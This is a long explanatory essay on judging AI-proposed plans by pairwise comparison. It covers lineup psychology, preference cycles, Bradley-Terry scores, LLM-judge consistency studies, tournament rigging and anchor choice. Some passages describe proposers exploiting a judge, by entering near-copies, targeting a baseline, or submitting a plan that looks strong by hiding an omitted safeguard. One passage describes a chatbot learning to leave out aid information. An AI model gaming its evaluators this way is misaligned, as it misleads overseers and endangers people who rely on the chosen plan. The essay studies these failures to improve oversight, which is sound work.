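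Wells tested his account with a crime staged in front of 200 witnesses. Half of them then saw a lineup of six that included the culprit, and the other half saw the same lineup with the culprit removed and not replaced. According to *Injecting Science Into Police Lineups*, an Association for Psychological Science article about a 2017 talk by Wells, all the witnesses knew that the culprit might be absent and that they could choose nobody.

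| Lineup | Chose the culprit | Chose an innocent person | Chose nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culprit present | 54% | 25% | 21% |
| Culprit removed | – | 68% | 32% |

If the 54% had truly recognised the culprit, the share of similar witnesses choosing nobody when he was missing should have risen from 21% to 75%, but it rose only to 32%. Most of the choices that would have gone to the culprit apparently went to someone else, and one filler's share rose from 13% to 38%. The witnesses could choose nobody, but most of them still chose the closest match left.

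The other people in a lineup, called fillers, can also make an innocent suspect look more like the culprit. In another staged-crime experiment that Wells and colleagues describe, the culprit was absent from the lineup and one innocent suspect matched the witnesses' general description of him. When the fillers didn't match the description, witnesses picked the suspect much more often and with greater confidence, though the share of witnesses who picked somebody stayed the same. This suggests that a judge might become more confident in plan A after seeing it next to two terrible plans, even though plan A is no safer.

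Real witnesses make similar mistakes. The Association for Psychological Science cites 11 field studies covering 6,734 police lineups, in which 41% of witnesses chose the suspect, 35% chose nobody and 24% chose a filler, a person the police knew was innocent. More than a third of the witnesses who chose someone therefore chose a filler. But we can't tell from these figures alone how the witnesses decided.

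Later researchers disputed whether relative judgment explains the errors. McAdoo and Gronlund (2016), in *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition*, describe a computer model that reproduced the results of the removal experiment with an absolute rule. Suppose a witness accepts any face that scores at least 5 out of 10 for similarity to the culprit. The culprit scores 9 and a filler scores 7, so the witness picks the culprit. If the culprit is removed, the witness picks the filler, because 7 is above the threshold. The witness applies the threshold both times and makes the error because it is too low.

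The same uncertainty affects a 1985 experiment in which some witnesses saw all the faces at once and others saw them one at a time. Seeing them one at a time reduced identifications of an innocent suspect from 43% to 17%, while identifications of the culprit fell only from 58% to 50%. The researchers took this as evidence that preventing comparisons is safer. But the witnesses who saw one face at a time may simply have become more cautious, which would also explain why they identified the culprit less often.

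McAdoo and Gronlund also tested whether witnesses who fail to recognise the culprit are only guessing. They showed 115 people a series of faces, then asked them to rank sets of three in which one face was familiar. If participants who failed to rank the familiar face first were then guessing, they should have ranked it second half the time, however well they had studied it. They ranked it second 61% of the time for well-studied faces and 57% for the others. The difference from chance is small, but it suggests that participants had some useful memory even of faces they failed to rank first. Participants knew that every set contained a familiar face, so the experiment did not test whether they could tell when no familiar face was present.

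Baldassari, Mah and Lindsay (2019) ran a more direct test in *Relative Vs. Absolute Judgment Strategies in Lineup Decision Making*. In four experiments, they told some witnesses to judge relatively and others to judge absolutely. Both groups made correct and false identifications at similar rates. This counts against the claim that comparing faces causes the errors, although the witnesses may not have judged the way they were told to.

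Comparing faces may even help. McAdoo and Gronlund describe a theory in which witnesses use the comparison to discount features that everyone shares. If everyone in the lineup has brown hair, hair color can't help the witness choose between them. Discounting shared features is sensible for finding the culprit in a group, but it would be a serious mistake in deciding whether a plan is acceptable. All four of the utility's plans omit the valve, so someone who discounted what they share would overlook the reason all of them should fail.

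More recent models of lineup decisions often combine comparative and absolute judgment. In the main version of the model in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025), a witness finds the strongest match and identifies that person only if the match exceeds a threshold. The paper also describes an older rule based on how far the best match is ahead of the second best. Under that rule alone, someone judging AI plans might approve a plan with a 4% risk because its only rival had a 40% risk.

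The removal experiment shows that people can accept a poor match even when they have the option to choose nobody, but it doesn't show whether they lacked a threshold or had one that was too low. The difference matters to the utility because judging the plans separately would help a judge who was relying on comparisons, while a judge with a lax standard would need a stricter one. A plan's judge also has advantages over a witness, such as the ability to run tests and ask for more information, so the experiment's percentages shouldn't be applied to plans.

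### When both responses are bad

People who compare AI responses also encounter pairs in which neither response is good enough. The result then depends on what the comparison's designers let them record and whether anyone uses that record.

HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset for training reward models, included the label "Neither response is valid". Rho and Lee point out that its creators used the label only to remove pairs from the data before training. This is understandable if the aim is to learn which of two reasonable responses people prefer, but it also removes the examples that could have taught a reward model when to reject both.

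PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from researchers at Peking University, records separately whether each response in a pair is safe, which one is more helpful and which one is less harmful. An entry can therefore label both responses unsafe and still mark one as less harmful. Training a reward model only on the choice of the less harmful response would discard the information that both were unsafe. Using the safety labels as well could teach a model to detect unsafe responses, at least of the kinds the dataset covers. However, the dataset covers responses to prompts, and a plan that sounds harmless can still be dangerous to carry out.

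Public comparison sites can collect the same information. On LMArena, people see responses from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one, but they can also say that neither is good enough. If a ranking counts that vote as an ordinary tie, each model gets half a win, just as it would if both responses had been excellent. The ranking then doesn't show why the voter chose neither.

The share of "both are bad" votes, counted separately, would be a useful measure of how often a comparison contains no acceptable option. Rho and Lee recommend using the share of rejections in training data this way. If it is very high, developers should improve the system that writes the responses; if it is very low, ordinary comparisons may be good enough. They also warn against removing or duplicating examples to balance the data, because this would shift the estimated zero. The share still depends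 on the questions people ask and how demanding they are, so a figure from a chat site would be a poor estimate for plans to replace pump software.

### When the least bad plan is the right choice

Choosing the least bad plan is right when somebody has to act and doing nothing would be worse. Suppose the utility's old controller software has a 12% chance of causing a serious outage this winter, and there is no time to ask for new plans. Refusing plan A, which has a 4% risk, would triple the danger to the residents.

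If there is time to ask for new plans, the utility has to count the risk of waiting. Suppose new proposals would take three months, and the old controller has a 3% chance of failing in that time. If it doesn't fail, the utility has a 50% chance of receiving a plan with a 1% risk, and otherwise it installs plan A, which has a 4% risk. The average risk after the wait is 2.5%, and the total risk of waiting is about 5.4%, so installing A immediately is safer. But if the old controller has only a 0.6% chance of failing during those months, the total falls to about 3.1%, and the utility should wait.

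A defender of comparison could go further and say that comparison is always enough. If the judge adds "keep the old controller" and "ask for more plans" to the list with A, B and C, the least bad option is by definition the best thing the utility can do. On this view, the 1% threshold is only a rough substitute for comparing a plan with unlisted alternatives.

That is correct, but the judge has to estimate the risks of options outside the comparison. The utility may know how often its old controller fails, but it can't inspect the plans it would receive in three months. A threshold based on experience with similar systems can be a better guide than a guess about those plans. Such a threshold also protects people who bear the risk without taking part in the choice. Hospital patients might reasonably want a fixed limit on outages, even if the utility thinks it has found the best use of its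 money.

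## What happens when preferences between plans run in a circle?

So far the water utility's three plans have differed only in risk, which puts A ahead of B and B ahead of C. Suppose the utility also cares about how long each plan takes and what it costs:

| Plan | Risk of a serious outage | Time to install | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 12 months | £3 million |
| B | 6% | 4 months | £4 million |
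| C | 9% | 8 months | £2 million |

Suppose three plans rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on risk; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on cost. A judge who prefers whichever plan is better on most criteria will choose A over B (safer and cheaper), B over C (safer and faster) and C over A (faster and cheaper). These verdicts form a preference cycle, so no ranking of the plans agrees with all three.

All three plans are unacceptable despite the cycle, because each still exceeds the utility's 1% limit on risk. The cycle matters to anyone who relies on comparisons to choose, because whichever plan they pick, the judge prefers another.

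### Where cycles come from

The judge in this example counts the criteria on which a plan is better and ignores how much better it is on each. Putting a price on risk and delay would remove the cycle, because total costs can't run in a circle. If each percentage point of risk is priced at £500,000 and each month of delay at £100,000, the total cost is £6.2 million for A, £7.4 million for B and £7.3 million for C, so A is cheapest. If a point of risk is priced at only £100,000, C is cheapest. But the people at the utility may find it very hard to agree on the prices.

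*Beyond Arrow* (2026), a paper on ranking language models by several measures at once, searched for such cycles in results on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects. Each measure, such as accuracy, running time or output length, counted as a vote on which of two models was better. The search found at least one cycle in 51 subjects. But it tried every set of three measures on many models, and one cycle was enough to count a subject, so the result doesn't show how often three particular models (or plans) would form a cycle.

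Several judges can produce a cycle even if each of them is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in 1785. If one engineer at the utility ranks the plans by risk, another by speed and a third by cost, the panel can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. If the three engineers ranked the plans at random, a cycle would be fairly rare. It would occur in 12 of the 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, but that figure may not apply to engineers with different priorities, because they don't rank at random.

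A single person can also have circular preferences. In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people pairs from a series of five gambles, in which the chance of winning rose slightly at each step while the prize fell. Some people chose the bigger prize between adjacent gambles, because the chances looked nearly the same, but the better chance between the first and last. A judge could form the same kind of circle by choosing the cheaper of two plans when their risks differ by 2 percentage points or less, and the safer plan otherwise. If three plans have risks of 4%, 6% and 8% and cost £5 million, £4 million and £3 million, the judge would prefer the 6% plan to the 4% plan and the 8% plan to the 6% plan, but the 4% plan to the 8% plan.

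Psychologists dispute how common circular preferences are. Tversky selected participants whom a preliminary test suggested were prone to them. Michel Regenwetter and two colleagues argued in 2011 that most of the evidence fits people who rank options consistently at any moment but change their ranking from one occasion to the next.

Random mistakes can look like circular preferences too. The panel in the Bradley-Terry example preferred A to B and B to C three times in four, and A to C nine times in ten. If the panel compares each pair once, the chance of a cycle is ¾ × ¾ × 1/10 + ¼ × ¼ × 9/10, or about 11%, even though one score per plan fits its preferences exactly. A judge who tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles.

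To tell a real cycle from one produced by chance, the judge has to repeat the comparisons. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) describes the weakest condition under which an overall order exists. If A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A must beat C at least half the time. The noisy panel meets this condition, but the utility's criteria don't.

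### The second debater always wins

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, Alice can win by opening with a plan that no other plan beats, but a cycle contains no such plan. If Alice proposes A, Bob replies with C. If she proposes B, he replies with A, and if she proposes C, he replies with B. Bob wins every time without saying anything false. If the judge follows the cycle only 70% of the time, Bob wins 70% of the debates.

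Circular preferences are bad for training as well as for choosing a plan. Alice loses whatever she proposes, so her reward gives her no reason to prefer plan A to plan C, even though A has less than half the risk. Bob learns to find whichever plan beats Alice's. Letting Alice answer with another plan would not help, because the two could go round the circle until they ran out of turns, and whoever spoke last would win.

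If Alice and Bob have to name their plans at the same moment, the game becomes rock, paper, scissors. Suppose Bob names A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. Alice can exploit this by always naming C, which wins half the time, draws a quarter of the time and loses a quarter of the time. If Bob instead names each plan a third of the time, Alice can't exploit him, because every plan she could name wins as often as it loses. The equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, is for both to choose at random with equal chances. Two perfectly trained debaters would therefore propose the 9% plan as often as the 4% plan.

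Xu and colleagues point out that the systems that mastered StarCraft and Dota 2 trained against a varied population of opponents, because when strategies beat each other in a circle, beating one opponent is poor evidence of overall strength. Training against varied opponents would also stop a proposer from learning only how to beat its latest rival, but there would still be no best plan among the three.

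A new plan might break the cycle. If someone proposes one that beats A, B and C, Alice can open with it and win. The utility can also avoid the cycle by holding a debate about whether plan A meets the 1% limit, without bringing up rival plans.

### What scores hide

Suppose a panel compares each pair of plans 100 times, and A beats B, B beats C and C beats A 70 times each. Each plan then wins 100 of its 200 comparisons, 70 against one plan and 30 against the other. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are the ones that correctly predict each plan's total wins. Three equal scores do this, because they predict 50 wins for each plan in every pairing. In the fitted model, the plans are therefore equally good and each has a 50% chance of winning any comparison, even though the panel has a clear preference in every pairing.

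In the model, a 70% win rate corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A should therefore lead B by 0.85, B should lead C by 0.85, and C should lead A by 0.85. These gaps add up to about 2.54, but with one score per plan, the gaps around a loop must add up to zero, so no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates.

Okahara and colleagues use this to split the results of any set of comparisons into two parts, one that differences in score can explain and one that is purely cyclic. In the 70% example, the entire result is cyclic. Their model estimates both parts and the uncertainty in each. When no full ranking exists, it can still produce a ranking of groups, along with the individual verdicts that the data support. They applied it to records of which animals dominate which, so nobody knows yet how well it would work with the handful of comparisons that a utility could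 make.

The plan with the highest score can also lose a direct comparison with another plan. Suppose a panel compares each pair of plans 100 times, and A beats B 90 times, B beats C 60 times and C beats A 60 times. A then has 130 wins, C has 100 and B has 70. A ranks first under the Bradley-Terry model, although the panel prefers C to A, because A's big win over B outweighs its narrow loss to C.

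### Pooling judges with different values

The same thing happens when developers combine many people's choices, even without a cycle. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studied what a reward model learns when people's choices depend on something missing from its training data, such as who is choosing or which criterion they have in mind. It proved that, given unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry scores rank the options by Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others.

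Borda count can reject the plan that a majority prefers to every alternative. Suppose three engineers rank the plans A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. Plan A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so its average vote share is 60%. Plan B gets 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B has the highest score. Without plan C, which every engineer considers worse than B, A would have won.

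If the three engineers who favour A falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who supply training data have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

They also worry that win rates don't measure how much is at stake for each person. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather read about something other than Pell Grants, which are US government aid for students from poorer families, so the chatbot learns to leave them out. This benefits most users slightly but does great harm to a few. A utility that pooled its customers' preferences could similarly end up with a plan that saves every household a few pounds but puts the hospital at risk.

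As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to estimate a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. On data that mixed ratings of a chatbot's helpfulness with ratings of its harmlessness, the method detected the conflict between the two, although the conflict was not labeled in the data. A wide range for plan B would indicate to the utility that its judges disagree, but the utility would still have to decide whose preferences should count.

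### Xu and colleagues' experiment

Language models increasingly judge AI output, so researchers have begun to check their preferences for cycles. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo compare 20 language models' responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval. Each judge saw every pair of responses twice in each order. The researchers averaged its preferences and treated an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. They looked most closely at four sets of three models whose abilities were more or less similar.

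The table gives the percentage of instructions on which a judge's three verdicts were inconsistent, with and without the rule about ties:

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 3.98 | 21.37 | 0.25 | 1.12 |
| Best far ahead, other two close | 5.96 | 22.48 | 1.24 | 0.25 |
| Top two close, third far behind | 3.98 | 22.86 | 0.99 | 1.86 |
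| All close | 8.45 | 20.87 | 2.86 | 1.99 |

Most of the inconsistencies in the first two columns of results, where the stronger judge looks much more consistent, are not cycles. They include cases where A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. These judgments may be sensible, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Without the rule about ties, both judges were inconsistent on fewer than 3% of instructions, and the weaker judge was no longer clearly worse.

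Much of the inconsistency came from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. The order of the responses changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging over both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer inconsistencies than showing each pair in a random order. Xu and colleagues argue that position bias can't be the only cause, because some inconsistencies remained where order made no difference. Their evidence is thin, at least for the three closely matched models, where only one of GPT-4-Turbo's 68 inconsistencies was of this kind.

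Asking GPT-4-Turbo to explain its reasoning before deciding reduced its position bias but raised the number of inconsistencies from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of points to consider, without asking it to explain its reasoning, lowered the number only slightly, to 64.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles among the 20 models when they averaged over all the instructions. They did find one when they used a single call with the responses in random order: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Even without cycles, rankings depended heavily on which model served as the common opponent. When each of the 20 models took that role in turn, only 20% of models kept the same rank throughout.

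Their remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley-Terry scores to the results. This raised the correlation with a ranking based on people's votes from 95.0% to 96.4%. They also propose a version that needs fewer comparisons, because it matches each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength, and it did almost equally well.

The remedy suits a ranking of language models because averaging over hundreds of instructions removes occasional cycles. A utility choosing a plan for one network has only one task, so the results for single instructions matter more to it than the lack of cycles in the average.

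### Newer judges

*Who can we trust?* (2026), a paper on combining the verdicts of several AI judges, describes the cycle problem as "pervasive". The measurements behind such claims differ so much that they are hard to compare:

| Study | Judges | Material | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses to instructions | Responses in an inconsistent group | 68% |
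| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama-4, Gemini-2.5 | Long answers | Cycles | 4.7%, 12.2%, 15.3% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models | Summaries | Sets of three that form a cycle | 0.8% to 4.1% |
| Brocai and Becker | Six models | School texts and essays | Sets of three that form a cycle | 0.0% |

The highest figure, 68%, comes from *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which counted every response in a group where the verdicts led from each member to every other and back, with a tie counting in both directions. With seven responses to a question, a few contradictory verdicts can pull most of them into one such group, so the 68% doesn't mean that two thirds of all sets of three were cycles. When the researchers trained a small judge on data with the contradictions removed, the figure fell from 64% to 51%. The judge's agreement with people rose only from 66.5% to 67.1%, so greater consistency did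 little to improve its accuracy.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a collection of human preferences between long answers to questions, found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with Llama-4 or Gemini-2.5. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. In judgments of coherence, cycles made up at most 4.1% of the possible sets of three. But eight summaries contain 56 such sets, so between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. For one document, 30% of the sets were cycles, which is more than coin tosses would produce on average. A utility comparing eight plans should expect cycles fairly often if its judge is like these.

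The most recent study, *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026), is more reassuring. It tested small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, on texts that people had already ranked or scored, and found no strict cycles. However, it counted a verdict as a tie if swapping the order of the texts changed it, which removes many of the unstable verdicts that produce cycles. One judge, Gemma-3-4B, was inconsistent on more than a quarter of all sets of three texts, nearly always because of ties. Its ranking still matched the human one about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was far more consistent. Brocai and Becker conclude that contradictions between nearly equal texts do little harm to a ranking. The same would be true of plans if the judge's verdicts were unstable only for plans of similar quality, but they may also be unstable because the judge can't detect a serious fault.

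None of these judges was choosing between courses of action. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, came closer by asking three small models which of two homeless households should get housing first, or which of two emergency patients a hospital should treat first. They counted cycles with an old formula:

number of cycles = number of sets of three − Σ s(s − 1)/2

Here s is the number of comparisons an item wins. The formula works because in any set of three without a cycle, exactly one item beats the other two, and the sum counts those sets. Plans A, B and C form one set and win one comparison each, so the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1 cycle.

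Llama 3 produced the fewest cycles in every dataset, but Qwen2.5 gave the most similar rankings when Pokharel and colleagues repeated the process with a different sample of comparisons. Having few cycles therefore doesn't guarantee that a second attempt would produce the same ranking. They also report that the rate of cycles stayed about the same as they added cases, whereas it should fall in a Bradley-Terry model with evenly spaced scores. This is weaker evidence against the Bradley-Terry model than it seems, because the smaller sets were random samples of the larger ones, and the average rate in random samples has to match the rate in the whole.

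### Choosing one plan from a cycle

Several voting rules can choose from a cycle without pretending that it is a ranking. To see how they differ, add a plan E with a 10% risk, an installation time of 9 months and a cost of £2.5 million. Plan E is worse than C on every criterion and loses to B on risk and speed, but it beats A on speed and cost. Treating each criterion as one vote gives these results:

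| Rule | With A, B and C | After adding E |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry scores | All equal | C first |
| Top cycle | A, B and C | A, B, C and E |
| Copeland score | All equal | B and C tie for first |
| Maximal lottery | One third each | One third each for A, B and C |

The top cycle is the smallest group of plans in which every member beats every plan outside the group. The judge discards the plans outside it and still has to choose among the rest. Sometimes the group includes too many plans. Here it includes E, even though C is better in every respect. A judge can fix that by first removing any plan that another plan beats on all criteria.

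A plan's Copeland score is the number of rivals it beats minus the number that beat it. It is easy to calculate and often gives a single winner when there are many plans, but with three plans in a cycle all the scores are zero. Adding a plan that nobody would carry out can also change the winner. Plan E gives B and C an extra win each and A an extra loss, which moves the safest plan out of first place. Gupta and Kumar compared a Copeland ranking with Bradley-Terry scores and three other methods on their summaries, and no method consistently agreed with people more than the others did. However, their data contained few cycles, so there were few cases where the methods could give different results.

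A maximal lottery picks a plan at random, with the chances set so that no other plan would beat the pick more than half the time. It is the equilibrium of the game in which Alice and Bob name plans simultaneously, and it never picks plan E. The chances are unequal when some wins in the cycle are larger than others. In the example where A beats B 90% of the time, and B beats C and C beats A 60% of the time, the lottery picks C two thirds of the time and A and B one sixth each, while the Bradley-Terry model ranks A first.

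In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed training language models towards an equilibrium of this kind, a method they called Nash learning from human feedback. A mixture is a natural aim for a chatbot, which answers many people and can give them different responses, but a utility will install its pump software only once. Drawing lots between A, B and C with equal chances means an average risk of 6.3%, compared with 4% for choosing A, so a utility that cares most about outages should choose A if it has to choose one of them.

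## How do tournament rules affect which plan wins?

To calculate a Copeland score or a maximal lottery, the judge has to compare every pair of plans. Four plans make six pairs, but eight make 28. An engineer might need a day to compare two plans for a pump network properly. Tournaments save time by skipping some pairs, but the choice and order of comparisons can decide which plan wins.

### Five ways to choose from eight plans

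| Structure | How it works | Comparisons for 8 plans | Comparisons for 64 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout | Losers drop out and winners meet until one plan is left | 7 | 63 |
| Sequential challenge | Each new plan faces the current leader, and the winner leads | 7 | 63 |
| Fixed baseline | Every plan faces the same reference plan | 8 | 64 |
| Swiss pairing | Plans with similar records meet, and nobody drops out | 12 | 192 |
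| Round-robin | Every plan faces every other | 28 | 2,016 |

With eight plans, a knockout or a sequential challenge takes seven comparisons, because each comparison eliminates one plan and seven must be eliminated. Comparing each plan with a fixed baseline takes eight comparisons, or seven if the baseline is one of the eight plans.

The number of comparisons in Swiss pairing, which many chess tournaments use, depends on how many rounds the organiser chooses. A common minimum is the number of times the field can be halved before one plan is left, which is three for eight plans. If there are no ties, four plans are unbeaten after one round, two after two rounds and one after three. Each round has four comparisons, so three rounds have 12. An organiser who wants a more reliable order for the other seven plans could run five rounds, with 20 comparisons.

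### Whoever sets the bracket can set the result

Suppose the utility holds a knockout between three plans in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Two plans meet in the first round and the third goes straight to the final:

| Skips the first round | First round | Final |
|---|---|---|
| A | B beats C | A beats B |
| B | C beats A | B beats C |
| C | A beats B | C beats A |

The plan that skips the first round always wins. An organiser who wants the utility to install C, the riskiest of the three, only has to let it skip that round, and C will win even if the judge makes no mistakes. In a sequential challenge, the plan that enters last has the same advantage.

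Computer scientists call this the tournament fixing problem. The organiser knows who would win every possible match and looks for a bracket in which a chosen player wins. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Tournament*, a 2026 paper, traces the question to work by Vu, Altman and Shoham in 2009. It notes that the problem is trivial if the results contain no cycle. The best plan then beats every opponent, so it wins from any place in the bracket.

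When pairwise results contain cycles, the organiser of a knockout can sometimes make any candidate win by choosing the starting order. *Voting Profiles Admitting All Candidates as Knockout Winners* (2024) constructs sets of voters' preferences that allow this in arbitrarily large knockouts. Finding the right order may take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, but *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (2022) cites several papers showing that it is usually easy when the results are partly random.

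*Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2015) studies a model in which n players have a true order, but the weaker player wins each match with a small probability. It shows that in large tournaments every player can win under some bracket, even if that probability is only about ln(n)/n. An example with 1,024 players suggests why so few upsets might be enough. The weakest player has to win ten matches to take the title. If upsets happen 1% of the time, it would beat about ten of the other 1,023, and the organiser can try to arrange for it to meet those ten.

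The organiser has to know the results in advance. Nobody at the utility would, but a language model that predicts the judge's verdicts could guess them well. The simplest protection is to draw the bracket at random after all the plans have been submitted. With three plans in a cycle, each then wins a third of the time, the same odds as in a maximal lottery.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose the eight plans have a clear order from best to worst, and the judge picks the better of any two 86% of the time. The best plan must win three rounds to win a knockout, so its chance of winning is 0.86³, or about 0.64. The utility therefore ends up with a worse plan more than a third of the time.

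| Rule | Comparisons | Chance that the best plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential challenge, best plan enters first | 7 | 35% |
| Sequential challenge, random order | 7 | 54% |
| Knockout | 7 | 64% |
| Knockout, best of three verdicts per match | 14 to 21 | 85% |
| Sequential challenge, best plan enters last | 7 | 86% |

The sequential challenge is worse than the knockout for the same amount of work, unless the best plan enters late. A plan that enters first has to win seven times in a row, while one that enters last has to win only once.

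Repeating each comparison helps a lot if the judge's mistakes are independent. If the judge overlooks a fault because it is buried in an appendix, a second and third reading may well miss it too, in which case the 85% is too optimistic. A round-robin also helps, because the best plan can lose a comparison and still finish first. But several plans may tie for first, so the utility would need a tie-breaking rule.

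A knockout is also a poor way to shortlist plans for closer examination, because the two finalists may not be the two best plans. Even with a perfect judge and a random bracket of eight plans, the second-best plan reaches the final only four times in seven. The rest of the time, it loses to the best plan in an earlier round.

### How proposers can exploit the rules

Proposers have good reason to study the tournament as well as the pumps.

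A proposer can improve a weak plan's chances by entering it several times with small changes. If the weak plan meets the best plan once, the judge wrongly prefers it 14% of the time. If the proposer fills all seven other places in the knockout with near-copies, one of them wins 36% of the time, again assuming that the judge's mistakes are independent.

Copying a rival's plan can be even more useful. Suppose someone adds a near-copy of A to the three plans in the cycle, making a four-plan knockout with three possible brackets. If A meets its copy in the first round, one of them wins the tournament. In the other two brackets C wins, because it beats both versions of A. The copy therefore raises C's chance of winning from one third to two thirds and reduces B's to zero. C's proposer would gain from entering the copy, but A's proposer would not.

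A proposer can also write a plan to beat one particular opponent. Suppose the utility uses plan A (4% risk, 12 months, £3 million) as a fixed baseline, and its judge again prefers whichever plan is better on most criteria. A proposer can submit plan F, which has a 20% risk, takes 11 months to install and costs £2.9 million. F beats A on two of the three criteria. Plan B loses to A, so F ranks above B, although B would beat F in a direct comparison because it is safer and faster. F would do badly in a round-robin, where it would also be compared with B and C.

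Proposers may also take more chances when only first place is rewarded. Suppose a proposer can write a steady plan that always deserves 6 out of 10, or an ambitious one that deserves 9 with a 20% chance and 2 otherwise. The ambitious plan averages only 3.4, but it wins 20% of the time against any number of steady rivals. Another steady plan's chance of winning would fall from 50% against one steady rival to 12.5% against seven, so the ambitious plan becomes more attractive as the field grows.

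This isn't always bad for the utility. If the judge scores the plans accurately, the ambitious plan wins only when it deserves a 9. If all eight proposers gambled, the best plan would deserve a 9 about 83% of the time, but the other 17% of the time every plan would deserve a 2. The proposers probably wouldn't all keep gambling, since one who switched to a steady plan would win 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for one who gambled. The greater danger is a plan that only looks like a 9. If a proposer leaves out a costly backup system, its plan may look like either the best one or an obvious failure, depending on whether the judge notices the omission.

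### How the choice of baseline changes a ranking

Tests of language models often use a fixed baseline, called an anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured how much the choice of anchor matters. They took 22 language models' responses to the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard-v2.0, a test of difficult technical questions and creative writing tasks. Five other models each judged every pair of responses to every prompt, for 866,250 comparisons in all. The researchers could then use each of the 22 models as the anchor and see how far the resulting ranking differed from the one based on all pairs.

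They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor in the main results was Gemma 3 27B, with a tau of 0.957, which means the ranking based on it reversed about 5 of the 231 pairs of models. The worst was OpenAI's o3, with a tau of 0.818, or about 21 reversed pairs.

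The strongest model, o3, was the worst anchor. Very weak models were also poor anchors, and models in the middle generally did best. An anchor can separate two models only if they get different verdicts against it. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those comparisons gave no information about how the others ranked. The same would happen if eight plans were each compared once with a baseline. A baseline with four plans above it and four below separates 16 of the 28 pairs, but a baseline that beats all eight separates none.

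Only 45% of the possible comparisons between two models were informative with o3 as the anchor, and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor on this measure. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that detecting a small difference between two models, where one wins 55% of the informative cases, would take about 1,370 prompts with o3 and about 1,010 with o3 Mini, both more than the test contains.

They also compared the rankings with people's votes on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). The gap in tau between the best and worst anchors ranged from 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. When all pairs were compared, the gap between the best and worst judges was 0.18. The researchers conclude that the choice of anchor matters about as much as the choice of judge. This probably understates the judge's effect slightly, because the extremes of 22 anchors are likely to be further apart than the extremes of five judges.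 None of the five judges was a commercial model.

For three models or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend comparing all pairs, which takes no more work than using an outside anchor. For a longer ranking, they suggest using a middling anchor and running a trial on a few prompts first. They make an exception when there is a natural baseline, such as an existing method that a new one is meant to improve on.

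The utility's older plan, which its engineers found just good enough, may be such a baseline. If all eight proposals lose to it, the comparisons don't show which proposal is best, but they suggest that the utility should install none of them. A baseline that works well for ranking plans may therefore be a poor choice for deciding whether to accept any. The study's results are also averages over 750 prompts, whereas the utility has only one task.

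### Google's Co-Scientist

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system that ranks research proposals by tournament. Nature Asia (2026) reports that the paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. A research proposal is closer to a plan than most of what researchers use to test AI judges, because someone has to decide whether to spend money and laboratory time on it.

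A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language to a system of several agents, all built on Google's Gemini 2.0 models. One agent writes hypotheses and proposals. Another reviews them and discards any that are plainly flawed, unoriginal or unsuitable. A ranking agent then compares the rest in pairs, in what Google DeepMind (2026) calls an "idea tournament".

Each proposal starts with an Elo rating of 1,200. In the standard Elo system, the ratings change after every match:

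new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the chance of winning that the two ratings imply, and K scales the change in ratings. If K were 32, two new proposals would have ratings of 1,216 and 1,184 after their first match. A surprising win moves the ratings further than an expected one. Because the ratings change after each match, they can depend on the order of the matches. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention that Chatbot Arena switched to Bradley-Terry scores for this reason.

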